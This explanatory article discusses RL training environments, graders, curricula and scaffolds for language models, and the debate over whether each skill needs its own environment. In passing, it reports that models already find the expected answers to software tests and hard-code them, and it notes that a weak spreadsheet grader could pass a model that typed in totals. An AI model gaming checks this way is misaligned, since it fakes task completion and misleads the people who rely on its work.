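# Does an AI model need a hand-built training environment for every skill?

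## What are training environments, scaffolds and curricula?

In the May 2025 podcast episode *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, Dwarkesh Patel asked two researchers from the AI company Anthropic whether a language model needs a purpose-built practice environment for every skill, which could mean a decade of working through sub-skills, or whether there is a more general way to learn new skills. One of them, Sholto Douglas, replied that it was a question of efficiency. Following the rest of the exchange requires some knowledge of how this kind of training works.

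### Learning from text and learning from attempts

A large language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training begins with pre-training, in which the developer runs an enormous amount of text through the network and adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting each next token (a word or piece of a word). Trenton Bricken, the other Anthropic researcher, described this to Patel as a very dense reward. The vocabulary might hold 50,000 tokens, and at every position in the text the model gets some credit for the probability it assigned to the correct one.

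Reinforcement learning (RL) comes afterwards. The developer gives the model a task, the model attempts it, a grader scores the result, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The process then repeats with the next batch of tasks. One complete attempt is called a rollout. A rollout may be a page of reasoning on a maths problem, while on an office task it is a long series of steps in which the model reads a file, changes something, checks the result and continues. The base model is the model before the RL stage under discussion. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), called RL against automatically checkable rewards the major new training stage of 2025.

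The weight update rests on comparison. In GRPO, a popular RL algorithm, the model makes several rollouts of the same task. Each rollout then gets an "advantage", which sets how hard the update pushes towards it or away from it:

advantage = (score of this rollout − mean score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used this method with groups of eight rollouts to train models to plan trips. Suppose one rollout succeeds and scores 1, and the other seven score 0. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the success gets an advantage of about +2.6 and each failure gets about −0.4. If all eight fail, every score equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the group provides no signal about which rollouts to reinforce.

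### One example: a pivot table

Barber and Denain, who interviewed people across the industry for the research institute Epoch AI, mention a simple case: a copy of Excel in which the model must build a pivot table showing revenue by region. (A pivot table is a summary. It takes, say, thousands of rows of sales records and totals them by category.)

The environment here is the spreadsheet program, the open workbook and the actions the model can take, such as clicking a menu, typing in a cell or running a script. The task is the instruction to make the table, together with a grader that compares the finished workbook with a reference solution.

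The same copy of Excel could support hundreds of other tasks, whereas a programming environment often holds just one. Barber and Denain also warn that the industry has no settled vocabulary. Some people use "environment" to mean a single container with a single task, and others use it to mean a whole collection. This matters for Patel's question because if one good spreadsheet clone covers pivot tables, charts and loan schedules, each new skill needs new tasks and graders, which take less work than rebuilding the software.

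Chi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Spreadsheet-RL*, built a training environment of this sort around the real Microsoft Excel. Each task has one or more starting workbooks, an instruction, a reference workbook and a list of cells to check. Every rollout gets its own copy of the files so that parallel attempts cannot overwrite each other. When the model stops, a separate Windows server opens the result in Excel, recalculates it and compares the listed cells with the reference, after rounding numbers to two decimal places. The rollout scores 1 if every listed cell matches and 0 otherwise.

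The grader's checks define the skill. A grader that compares only values would also pass a model that added up the regions in Python and typed in the totals without making a pivot table. A builder who wants to require a pivot table has to add another check.

Not every task can be graded by such a simple comparison. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) describes graders that range from fixed programs to a second language model that judges the work against a rubric, a list of marking criteria, sometimes using its own tools. Microsoft's *Echoverse TechReport 2* (2026) explains why developers use copies of websites and applications for training. The live web does not reset after an attempt, slows down automated traffic, and has no record of the right answer for a grader to use.

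### Four kinds of help

The grader in Spreadsheet-RL gives an outcome reward, a score for the final result alone. A dense reward also credits partial progress. If the base model almost never gets the pivot table right, nearly every rollout scores 0. Its trainers could then help in several ways.

They could give partial credit. The grader might award a quarter of the marks each for selecting the full range of data, putting the regions in the rows, adding up revenue instead of counting sales, and getting the totals right. Two failed rollouts might then score 0.25 and 0.5, and the algorithm can learn from the difference. *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses a grader like this for repairing broken AI training jobs. The model has to name the fault, compute some intermediate quantities and correct the settings, and a fixed program marks each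 part. A judging model may be able to recognise good intermediate steps when no program can. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) uses one to give credit on maths problems for finding any of five key components of the solution.

They could also turn a subtask into a separate task with its own grader, such as "select the whole table, including the header row" or "change this summary from a count to a sum". Bricken compared this with school homework, which teachers break into small parts, perhaps with one hard problem at the end that the student has to do unaided.

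A demonstration is a record of somebody doing the job. The model learns to imitate it token by token, which makes the feedback about as dense as in pre-training. Bricken gave the example of a person who had never opened Photoshop and would want to watch someone else edit a photo first. The demonstrator can be another model. Wu and colleagues had a stronger model plan trips, kept 1,198 of its successful rollouts and trained three smaller models on them. Before this training, the smaller models produced a fully acceptable plan 0%, 0% and 0.1% of the time. Afterwards they did so 6.9%, 12.2% and 19.7% of the time, in order of size, and RL could start from there.

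A curriculum is a rule for which tasks the model trains on and when, usually from easier to harder. For the pivot table, the trainers might begin with twenty tidy rows and three regions, move on to several thousand rows, and then add misspelt region names and missing figures. Each environment in *RLVE* (2025) has an adjustable difficulty level. In the one that teaches sorting, a higher level means a longer list.

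A curriculum can apply to the reward too. Wu and colleagues compared a reward with partial credit, a pure pass/fail reward and a staged reward that began with partial credit and ended with pass/fail. Their smallest model did best with the staged reward (34.9% success, against 33.8% for pass/fail and 33.1% for partial credit). Their largest did best with partial credit (62.8%, against 60.9% for pass/fail and 57.0% for the staged reward). The gaps are only a few points on a single kind of task, and every run started from a model already trained on demonstrations, so the comparison provides little evidence about a model that never succeeds.

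### Pass rates

How much help a task needs depends on where the model starts. The pass rate is the share of its attempts that succeed. A related measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If the pass rate is p and the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, which gives the formula in *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024):

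pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that builds the pivot table correctly in 2% of its attempts therefore has about a 72.6% chance of at least one success in 64. Lower pass rates look much worse:

| Pass rate | 8 attempts | 64 attempts | 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 14.9% | 72.6% | 92.5% |
| 0.5% | 3.9% | 27.4% | 47.4% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 1.3% |

The 2% row is close to what builders aim for. Several people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted a minimum pass rate of 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts.

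An average pass rate can hide large differences between tasks. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tested Codex, an early programming model from OpenAI, on 164 short problems. It solved 28.8% of them with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred. If every problem had a 28.8% pass rate, a hundred attempts would have solved practically all of them. But the problems varied widely in difficulty. Three of those printed in the paper had pass rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Chen and colleagues also caution against estimating the chance of at least one success in k attempts by putting a measured pass rate p into the simple formula 1 − (1 − p)^k, because the result is biased. They instead make n attempts per problem, count the number c that succeed, and average 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k) over all problems, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose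 b items from a.

### Two things called a scaffold

Partial credit, subtasks, demonstrations and hints are training scaffolds. They help the model while it learns, and the trainers remove them afterwards, so the finished model gets only the workbook and the instruction. Patel used the word "scaffold" in this sense.

AI developers use the word "scaffold" for something else. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines a scaffold as additional software that helps AI systems perform certain tasks. *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, uses the word for all of an agent's fixed code and text: the standing instructions, the program that carries out the model's commands, and the routine that extracts its answer. This software is also called a harness, which avoids the confusion. A harness stays in place while the model is in use, and adding one doesn't change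 the model's weights.

Chi and colleagues measured both on the same small model, with a public set of 912 spreadsheet tasks. With only basic tools, the model passed 12.0% of them. Adding spreadsheet instructions, which told it to inspect the sheet, make a small edit and verify it, raised this to 15.6%. Better tools raised it to 19.3%. One of these tools deletes columns correctly. The model's own code tended to delete them one by one in a loop, so the remaining columns shifted left and the next deletion removed the wrong one. RL training, which came after these changes, raised the pass rate to 23.4%. The harness therefore accounts for 7.3 of the 11.4 points gained, and the training for 4.1.

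The two overlap in practice. Chi and colleagues had no demonstrations, and they relied on the harness to give the model enough early successes for RL to begin, as a training scaffold does. But they did not remove it at the end, and it is unclear whether it could be removed. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026), researchers trained a model to reproduce without a harness what another model of the same size did with one. More data and training did not close the gap between the two models in the settings they tested.

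### From a full lesson plan to a bare goal

The most manual option is to prepare all the training material for each skill by hand. To teach pivot tables, people build a clone of a spreadsheet program, write tasks in order of difficulty, decide how to grade them and record demonstrations. They then repeat the process for charts and for accounting software.

Automation can take over much of this. In *RLVE*, an environment consists of a question template, a program that generates problems and a program that verifies answers, so a single environment can produce as many tasks as needed. The environment for broken training jobs produces 1,200 training tasks from thirty basic types. Chi and colleagues collected 18,855 discussion threads from an Excel help forum and had coding agents turn them into 5,928 tasks with reference solutions, without human experts. People still chose the software and designed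 the pipeline, but they didn't write tasks for individual skills.

Developers also train on many varied environments and hope for transfer, or improvement on tasks the model never trained on. The training might then include no pivot tables at all. The spreadsheet model is a modest example of transfer. After training on the forum tasks, its pass rate on a separate set of professional tasks rose from 8.4% to 17.2%, though on the real-estate tasks it stayed at 1.1%. All of these tasks were in Excel, so the model was still being tested on tasks fairly similar to those it trained on.

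At the far end of the scale, the model gets only the workbook, the instruction and a final reward of pass or fail, and it keeps trying. Douglas thought this would eventually work if the final reward was good enough, and that companies choose between paying for people's time and paying for computation. Even this setup needs somewhere for the model to act and some way to measure the result, so it still involves an environment, though it may be a very general one.

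### Three separate questions

Patel's question contains at least three, and an answer to one of them does not settle the others.

A model that passes a pivot table task 2% of the time can probably learn the skill without help, because training will regularly produce successes for an outcome reward to reinforce. If the pass rate is zero, it is much less clear that the model can learn the skill this way.

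A model with a 2% pass rate succeeds once in 50 rollouts on average, and a model with a 0.01% pass rate succeeds once in 10,000. Early in training, Chi and colleagues' rollouts were about 16,000 tokens long. At that length, the first model needs about 800,000 tokens per success and the second needs 160 million. Both can learn the skill in principle, but a company might well pay someone to write a marking scheme for the second.

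**Must people build the help separately for each skill?** A model may need a lot of partial credit and a long curriculum without people having to build either one for that skill, if a judging model supplies the credit and a generator supplies the tasks. Conversely, a company may pay for handmade lessons in a skill the model could have learned alone, because the lessons cost less than the computation.

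## Why do some people expect every skill to need its own environment, and why do others disagree?

Douglas told Patel that companies trade people's time against computation because scaffolding is expensive to produce. He compared producing it to paying mathematics PhD students to mark other students' work, which is affordable for only a few students. He said the best balance between people's time and computation varies by task and depends heavily on how likely the model already is to take sensible actions.

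Patel thought the economics should favour scaffolding for models more than for people. Training one mathematician produces one mathematician, whereas a company can run any number of copies of a trained model and spread the cost of a lesson over all of them. Douglas replied by pointing to where the money was going. Nvidia, which sells the chips, had far higher revenue than Scale AI, which sells training data. If companies spent on people as they spent on computation, he said, Scale's revenue would be more like $10 billion. (Scale was also a sponsor of the episode.)

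That comparison describes budgets in 2025, and several explanations fit it. Companies might spend less on people because most skills don't need a hand-built environment, or because building an environment costs little compared with running the model's attempts in it.

Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said there was no evidence that models learn as efficiently as people. His colleague Bricken suspected that models learn less efficiently partly because they are smaller than human brains. He compared a model of about 2 trillion parameters with a brain's estimated 30 to 300 trillion synapses, though he said he didn't know how to convert one into the other. He also said that larger models learn from fewer demonstrations. By his reasoning, the need for hand-built environments should shrink as models grow.

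### Patel's dilemma

Seven months later Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, turned his question into an argument. His targets were people who expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) within a few years and also welcome the rapid growth of RL. By AGI he means, roughly, a system that could completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs. The argument has four steps:

1. AI companies are building particular skills into their models, and a whole supply chain of firms sells them environments for web browsing, financial modelling in Excel and so on.
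2. Models will either soon learn on the job in a self-directed way, or they won't.
3. If they will, building the skills in beforehand is pointless.
4. If they won't, AGI is not imminent, because human workers pick up much of what makes them useful on the job.

His most vivid example is robotics. With very little practice, people can do useful work with today's robots by remote control, so the hardware is good enough. But the robots lack a model that can learn as quickly as people do, so companies have to go into a thousand different homes to collect examples of folding laundry and picking up dishes.

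Patel also argues that the companies do not expect their models to generalise well soon, because if they did, they would not buy all these environments.

The weakest step is the claim that learning on the job would make pre-built skills pointless. Suppose an environment costs B to build and use, N customers need the skill, and each customer's copy of the model would otherwise spend c learning it on the job. Teaching it once is cheaper whenever

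B < N × c

If B is $1 million and c is $20, both invented figures, the environment pays for itself at 50,000 customers, even if the model is an excellent learner. Patel raises this objection and accepts it for common tools such as browsers and terminals. But then an outsider can infer very little about how well a company expects its models to learn from the fact that it bought a browser environment, because it would have bought one either way.

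Patel's PowerPoint example is better evidence. Some people with short timelines say that companies only need RL to produce a superhuman AI researcher, and that a million copies of it can then work out how to learn efficiently from experience. Patel points out that under this plan, nobody would need to teach a model how consultants make slides. This is a good argument against the claim that the plan explains all of the spending, but it is weaker evidence of pessimism, because a company can sell slide-making this year while it works on something more ambitious.

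Patel finds the plan implausible. People have been trying to find the algorithm for AGI for most of a century, and he doubts that a system without a child's ability to learn will find it. This is a reason for doubt, but it doesn't rule the plan out, because inventors don't need to have the ability they are trying to build. Mediocre chess players, for example, wrote programs that beat world champions. In a 2026 interview with the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, Patel broke the case for the plan into separate claims, including that AI research is easy to verify and that automating it could fit four or five years of progress into one. If the plan works, few skills may need handmade environments.

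### The case in between

The dilemma also treats learning on the job as something models either have or lack, but later in the same essay Patel himself predicts that continual learning (lasting improvement from experience after release) will arrive gradually. He compares it with in-context learning, in which a model adapts to examples or instructions in its current input without its weights changing. GPT-3 showed how powerful in-context learning could be, and developers have been improving it since. Patel expected AI companies to release something they would call continual learning in 2026, and human-level continual learning to take another five to ten years.

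For those five to ten years, models would learn some things on the job, but less than a person would. Pre-built skills would help such a model, because a copy that already knows Excel only has to learn a firm's reporting conventions, not the menus as well. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also sees no conflict between the two efforts. The Transcript Desk reports in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype* that he called continual learning "the thing we're building" and denied that it was a departure from current work.

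The environments are still useful in the middle case, but that case gives much less support to short timelines. If human-level learning on the job is five or ten years away and most jobs require it, Patel's conclusion about AGI still follows. Someone who accepts that timeline but rejects the conclusion has to argue that models can do most jobs without that ability.

### Skills that only one employer needs

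Patel thinks they can't, mainly because of a conversation at a dinner. A biologist said her recent work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook deep learning problem and that they could easily train a model for it.

Both of them could be right. But this laboratory prepares its slides in its own way, and a model trained on them may be of little use to the laboratory next door. The biologist will also have a different small task next week. In the inequality above, N is now 1, so the developer has nobody to share the cost with. Patel claims that jobs consist largely of tasks like this, about a hundred a day, and that they change from day to day even for the same person. He concludes that no predefined set of skills could automate even a single job.

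This differs from the worry in his original question, because a decade of work on sub-skills would at least end. If the skills that matter are local and keep changing, the list of skills to train never ends, and building environments faster doesn't help much.

Douglas had conceded part of this in May. He suspected that a model would become incredible at whatever Patel wanted if somebody built an RL feedback loop for Patel's podcast, but customers had no way to do that. Models could only write notes to themselves and read them later. He considered it an open question whether notes are enough or the weights also have to change.

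But Patel doesn't estimate how much of a typical job is local in this sense, and one dinner conversation isn't enough evidence for an estimate. Local tasks also don't necessarily require local training. A model with good general vision might do the macrophage job after reading a page of instructions and looking at thirty labelled slides, much as a new technician would. The laboratory would then need good records and a patient colleague, but not a training environment.

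### Expert systems, again

Patel's essay draws on Beren Millidge's (2025) blog post *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, which makes the same complaint from the developer's side. In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers built "expert systems" by interviewing specialists and writing down their knowledge as explicit rules. Millidge thinks AI companies are now doing this again on a large scale. Experts now record many examples of their reasoning instead, and developers train models to imitate them. Companies also buy pixel-perfect copies of sites such as Airbnb and Amazon, along with human demonstrations of most common ways to use them.

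Millidge argues that forecasters give clever algorithms too much credit for progress that came from better data. He says two open models, Meta's Llama 2 and Alibaba's Qwen3, have practically identical designs and training set-ups, yet Qwen3 performs vastly better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on large amounts of synthetic maths, code and multiple-choice questions, close to what the benchmarks measure. He likens Qwen3 to a child drilled for one exam since birth, who easily beats a child from the jungle despite having no more natural ability.

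He infers from all this effort that current systems still lack the core of learning that an AGI would need. In his view, covering every human skill with experts and hand-coded tasks would be enormously expensive and very slow, and it probably wouldn't lead to superintelligence.

This moved him only "slightly" towards longer timelines, and he describes the post as theoretically "just vibes". He proposes testing where the gains come from by training a 2022 recipe and a 2025 recipe on both 2022 data and 2025 data, with the same amount of computation. *pretraining progress is mostly data* reports a similar experiment, which compares the advances in model design between GPT-2 and a later open model, OLMo-2, with the improvement in open training data between 2019 and 2025. On what the article calls a naive interpretation, most of the progress from 2019 to 2024 was better data engineering.

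That supports Millidge on pre-training, but it doesn't show that every skill needs its own training, because data could account for most of the progress and still teach skills that nobody targeted. The comparison with expert systems fails for the same reason. A rule about bacterial infections could not help a program configure a computer, whereas the spreadsheet model described earlier roughly doubled its score on professional tasks that were absent from its training.

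### Buying breadth

In February 2026, Patel asked Anthropic's chief executive why companies are teaching models to use Slack if an agent that learns on the fly is close (*Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*).

Speaking only for Anthropic, Amodei said its goal was not to teach every possible skill. He compared RL to the early GPT models, which he had seen up close. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on a narrow set of literary text (he recalled that it was fan fiction), and it did not generalise well to other kinds of writing. GPT-2 was trained on web pages that people had linked to on Reddit, and broad generalisation began. He remembered giving a model a list of house sizes and prices, and it continued the pattern by in effect performing a rough linear regression, which it had never seen in that form. He thinks RL is going the same way. Developers began with maths competitions, moved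 on to code, and are now adding many other tasks. He expects generalisation to increase as they add more.

If he is right, the Slack environment is one sample among many, and it is useful mostly because it helps the model learn to use other software.

One problem with the analogy is that the web pages already existed. People had written them for their own reasons and Reddit users had sorted them by voting, so adding another subject took almost no extra work. *pretraining progress is mostly data* puts the open version of that collection at only about 9 billion tokens. No similar collection of millions of gradable office tasks exists, so somebody has to supply working software, tasks and a grader for each new kind of work. The grader also has to be sound, because a bad one rewards the wrong behaviour, whereas a bad web page only wastes a few tokens. Douglas said that models already look for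 the expected answers to software tests and write them directly into the code.

Breadth is also harder to get from environments than from web text. Web text covers whatever people like to write about, while environments cover what their builders thought of, what customers will pay for, and what a program or judging model can grade. Even a very large collection of environments could therefore leave out most of the work the biologist does in a week.

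Automation makes building training environments more like collecting data. Spreadsheet-RL, for instance, took its tasks from existing help-forum threads. Where people have recorded problems and their solutions, developers can collect tasks almost the way they collected web pages. This works best for software with busy forums and worst for practices known only within one laboratory.

Millidge's account of what happened after GPT-2 also complicates Amodei's analogy. If Millidge is right about Llama 2 and Qwen3, the later gains came from training data aimed at particular abilities, and broad data alone was no longer enough. Amodei could answer that his claim is about when generalisation begins, and that targeting helps afterwards. But nobody knows how many environments would be equivalent to a general scrape of the web. Amodei gave no figure and no measurements of transfer, so his analogy is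 best read as a prediction.

His second reply applies more directly to company-specific skills. A model can read a million tokens of context, which would take a person days or weeks, and he regards what it learns there as a somewhat weaker and shorter-lived form of learning on the job. In his example, a model reads a company's code, which a new engineer might need six months to understand. He thinks that this kind of learning, together with broad training, may be enough for most of the economic effect. He also saw a good chance that the industry would solve continual learning within a year or two.

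Patel objected that code is unusual because so much of what a programmer needs to know is in the files. His video editors spend months learning his taste and his audience's, and little of that is written down. He had also built tools for plain text jobs, such as choosing the best clips from a transcript. He rated the models' work at perhaps seven out of ten, and he had no ongoing way to help them improve as he could with an employee. Amodei answered that a capable enough system would study the old interviews, the edit history and the audience's reactions, and would ask questions. He guessed, at roughly even odds, that within one to three years an AI would match an editor with six months' experience.

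Both men seem to be right about the cases they picked. In programming, written records can stand in for months of experience, but Patel's failed tools show that this doesn't happen automatically when the records are thin. Neither man had data on how many jobs resemble each case.

Amodei also has a large financial interest in the answer, since Anthropic's value depends on its models becoming broadly useful soon. Douglas and Bricken work for the same company. Firms that sell training data and environments have the opposite incentive, to say that handmade lessons will stay necessary. Mercor (2025), which supplies human experts for AI training, wrote that people will have to train agents as long as there are tasks that people can do and agents can't. Patel takes advertising from firms in this business, including Labelbox, which used its sponsor slot in the Amodei interview to offer RL tasks and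 environments.

### A pipeline that keeps adding skills

One reader of Millidge's post accepted nearly all of it but still expected AI to transform the economy. The reader argued that AI companies have a process for finding valuable skills their models lack, building data or environments to teach them, and adding these to the next big training run, so each model lacks fewer skills than the last. This process is far less efficient than a human brain, and the result may never count as AGI by Millidge's standard. But it could still automate most jobs within a decade or so, and go on to automate new jobs as they appear.

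The reader thought three things could speed it up. Models already improve at some things nobody trained them on (the reader's example was Pokémon), so each new skill might need less training than the last. AI systems that write code can help build the environments. Even partly automated AI research might find a better learning method within a few years.

A long list of separately taught skills could put many people out of work without adding up to a humanlike mind. Patel's argument leaves this possibility open. He concludes that AGI is not imminent because models can't learn on the job. That doesn't rule out drastic change soon, though many readers will think it does.

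It is less clear how fast the pipeline would run. *trust me bro just one more rl scale up* (2025) argues that better environments already drove a substantial part of the progress of late 2024 and 2025, so they are part of the existing trend and no reason to expect a jump above it. By contrast, Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that companies would need millions of recorded attempts at every job, which could take years or decades to collect. It concludes that such shortages would slow an AI-driven acceleration of progress but not stop it.

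Patel's point about local skills is the most serious problem for the pipeline, which works by finding skills that many customers need. If the work left after Excel, email and the browser consists of many small tasks specific to each employer, the pipeline would automate parts of nearly every job but very few jobs completely.

### What each view predicts

The researcher Ajeya Cotra has suggested one observation that would help. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a published conversation, she asks how well training on data that is easy to collect, such as games and simulated environments, carries over to messier real tasks like booking flights. Strong transfer would favour Amodei, and weak transfer would favour Millidge. The other disagreements need different evidence:

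| View | Expected if it is right | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Douglas: a trade between scaffolding and computation | With a sound final reward and enough attempts, models reach skills that nobody broke into steps | Some skills stay at zero success however many attempts the model makes |
| Patel: local skills block automation | Models good at common software stop improving in jobs with few written records | A model matches an experienced employee in such a job after ordinary feedback |
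| Millidge: experts must cover each skill | Models improve mainly where companies bought data | Untargeted skills improve about as fast |
| Amodei: environments buy breadth | Each varied batch of environments helps with unfamiliar work, and new skills need less training | Gains stay within software and tasks that resemble the training set |
| The pipeline: one skill after another | The cost of adding a skill falls, and whole occupations follow | Costs stay flat, or jobs remain unfinished after models learn the common skills |

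Claims about transfer are hardest to check on commercial models, because AI companies say little about what they train on. When a new model is unexpectedly good at something, outsiders can't tell whether the skill carried over from other training or the company built an environment for it.

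## Why does reinforcement learning stall on hard tasks, and how does scaffolding help?

Douglas's claim that a model will eventually learn from a bare pass or fail depends on how often the model passes. In GRPO, the algorithm described earlier, a rollout affects the weights only if its score differs from the scores of other rollouts of the same task. *Token Hidden Reward* (2025) sets the method out for pass/fail rewards, with q for the share of the group that succeeds. The mean score is then q and the standard deviation is √(q(1 − q)), so the formula (reward − group mean) ÷ standard deviation becomes:

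advantage of a success = √((1 − q) ÷ q)

advantage of a failure = −√(q ÷ (1 − q))

For groups of eight, including the earlier example with a single success, this gives:

| Successes | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure | Total push towards successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 2.65 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 3.46 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 4.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 2.65 |
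| 8 | 0 | none | 0 |

Eight successes are as useless as eight failures. In both cases the standard deviation is 0 as well, so programs add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero, as *OR Else* (2026) explains. (The exact numbers also depend on how the program computes the standard deviation. The version that divides by seven instead of eight gives +2.47 and −0.35 for a single success.)

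### Why a 50% pass rate gives the most signal

Suppose the model passes a task with probability p. Its average score is p. A success lies 1 − p above that average and happens with probability p, while a failure lies p below it and happens with probability 1 − p. The variance, or average squared distance from the mean, is therefore

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p) = ¼ − (p − ½)²

The last form shows that the variance is largest, at 0.25, when p is 50%. When p is 2%, it is 0.0196, about a thirteenth as large. Two attempts at the same task get different results with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the variance, and GRPO learns only when results within a group differ. A group of eight attempts contains both a pass and a fail 99% of the time when p is 50%, but only 15% of the time when p is 2%.

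Dividing by the standard deviation partly compensates for this. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the division gives larger advantages to groups that nearly all pass or nearly all fail. Without it, the lone success in eight would get +0.875 instead of +2.65. But in a group with no successes, the numerator is zero, so every advantage is zero whatever the denominator.

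A success also doesn't identify which moves helped. GRPO with a single final score gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so if the model made nine useful moves and one pointless one, the update reinforces all ten. Only further successes without the pointless move can separate it from the useful ones. The model therefore needs more successes on a long task than on a short one, even though it succeeds less often.

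### A run that never scored

Verma's book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a first serious training run that stalled completely, scoring 0.000 for 156 steps. The task was far beyond the base model, and every attempt failed an exact pass/fail check, so all the attempts in every group scored zero. Verma had no easier tasks for the model to start on and no rule for stopping the run early.

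The reward began to climb after training switched to an easier starting task that led up to harder ones. Verma also suggests in the book that a short round of imitation beforehand is often the easiest fix for a stall like this. The book doesn't compare the two remedies on this task, so the run shows that the update rule can stall as the arithmetic predicts, but not which remedy was necessary.

Two other runs in the book complicate the diagnosis. In one, a model had to combine a few given numbers to reach a target. All of its first attempts failed because Verma had capped answers at 256 tokens, which was too few for the model to finish its working. With a cap of 1,024 tokens, only about 3% of attempts hit the limit, and the final version scored 2.96 out of roughly 3. A curriculum would have been wasted effort because the model only needed more tokens.

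In the other, a larger model practised competition maths, and about 70% of its training steps had zero reward and zero loss. Verma drafted an order to stop the run, then noticed that the model was learning from the remaining steps, which had groups with mixed scores averaging 0.48. The share of groups whose rollouts all score the same is more informative here than the average reward. These are one person's accounts of runs on one or a few graphics processors, mostly without repeats, but the failures follow from the formula, and anyone training with GRPO can check for them.

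### Ten steps in a row

Long tasks reach near-zero pass rates quickly, even when the model is fairly good at each part. Suppose a job has ten steps, the model gets each one right 30% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the result. The chance of a clean attempt is

0.3¹⁰ ≈ 0.0000059

which is one success in about 169,000 full attempts. With groups of eight, only one group in roughly 21,000 would contain a success. And because a pass/fail grader looks only at the end, the model carries on after its first mistake, so one success costs about 1.7 million steps of work.

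Now suppose something checks each step as the model takes it. If a step is wrong, the environment returns to the last good state and the model tries again. Each step takes 1 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 3.3 tries on average, so the whole job takes about 33 step attempts.

The comparison assumes that all steps are equally hard, that success at one step doesn't affect the chance of success at the next, and that the model can't notice and fix its own mistakes. Real agents sometimes recover from mistakes, which makes long tasks easier than 0.3¹⁰ implies. The second half of the comparison also assumes a perfect check. If the check passes one in twenty bad steps, only about a third of the finished jobs will be correct at every step.

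The environment also has to allow returning to an earlier state. This is easy with a workbook, which can be copied after every action, but impossible once an email has gone to a customer. There also has to be a way to recognize a good intermediate state. For a programming task, existing software tests may be enough. A financial model may require an accountant who can say what the sheet should contain after a given step, or a record of the finished job from which a program can work out the stages.

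With checkpoints, a model that gets each step right 30% of the time finishes the ten-step job in about 33 step attempts. To finish it without checkpoints half the time, the model must get each step right 93% of the time. Checkpoints keep the number of attempts manageable while training raises the rate from 30% to 93%.

The number of attempts in this example also depends heavily on the model's initial success rate. If the model got each step right 60% of the time instead of 30%, it would need only about 165 full attempts per success, because doubling the rate at each of ten steps multiplies the overall pass rate by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. A moderately better base model can therefore make a whole set of checkpoints unnecessary, as Bricken expected to happen as models grow.

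### What each kind of help changes

A dense reward changes how the task is scored but not the task itself. If the grader gives a point for each step completed before the first mistake, the model still almost never finishes the ten-step job. But 94% of groups of eight rollouts now contain different scores, because some rollouts get past the first step and others don't. The model can learn the first step, so it reaches the second more often, and so on. The designer must be able to score unfinished work in a way that tracks real progress. Unlike retrying from checkpoints, this doesn't require the environment to return to an earlier state.

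Splitting the job into separate subtasks lets the model practise step seven alone, at a 30% pass rate, instead of reaching it about once in 1,400 attempts. But someone has to know where to divide the job, prepare a realistic starting state and write a grader for each subtask, and check that the subtasks fit together afterwards. A model that has only practised step seven on tidy inputs may struggle with the output of its own step six.

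Demonstrations raise the pass rate before RL begins. Schaal studied this for control tasks in *Learning From Demonstration* and observed that people rarely try to learn a task from scratch, because they take their first strategies from instruction or from watching others. For language models, Verma suggests that a few hundred to a few thousand good examples are often enough to produce a mixture of passes and failures. A person or another model must already be able to do the task, but nobody has to be able to explain how, so demonstrations suit skills that experts find hard to put into words.

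A stronger model can also score each token in the learner's own attempts by the probability it assigns to that token. Verma recommends this for tasks where success is too rare for RL. However, the book's only completed test used school maths that the learner had nearly mastered, and the gain of about one point was within the noise.

One form of scaffolding starts attempts near the goal. The trainer restores the ten-step job to the state after nine correct steps and asks for the tenth, which the model gets right 30% of the time. Once the model does this reliably, the trainer starts it one step earlier. If it now gets the last step right 90% of the time and the ninth 30% of the time, it completes both 27% of the time, so the pass rate never falls near zero. The trainer can get these partly finished jobs by cutting off a single good demonstration at different points, and nobody has to explain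 why each intermediate state is good. But the environment must be able to start from the middle, and the model may learn only the route that the demonstrator took.

Starting with easier tasks changes the order of practice but not the tasks or their graders. A two-step version of the job has a 9% pass rate and a three-step version 2.7%, both high enough for training to begin. The trainer has to know what makes a task easier, and the easier version has to use the same skill as the hard one. For example, practice on short spreadsheets prepares a model for long ones only if it learns a method that works on both, rather than reading the answer directly off the sheet.

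### When breaking up a task makes it learnable

In the ten-step example, help saves a lot of computation, but training could eventually succeed without it. *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (2022) proves a stronger result about a puzzle called bit-subset parity. The input is a string of d digits, each zero or one. A hidden rule picks out half of the positions, and the answer is whether the number of ones in those positions is odd or even. The model has to learn the rule from examples of inputs and answers.

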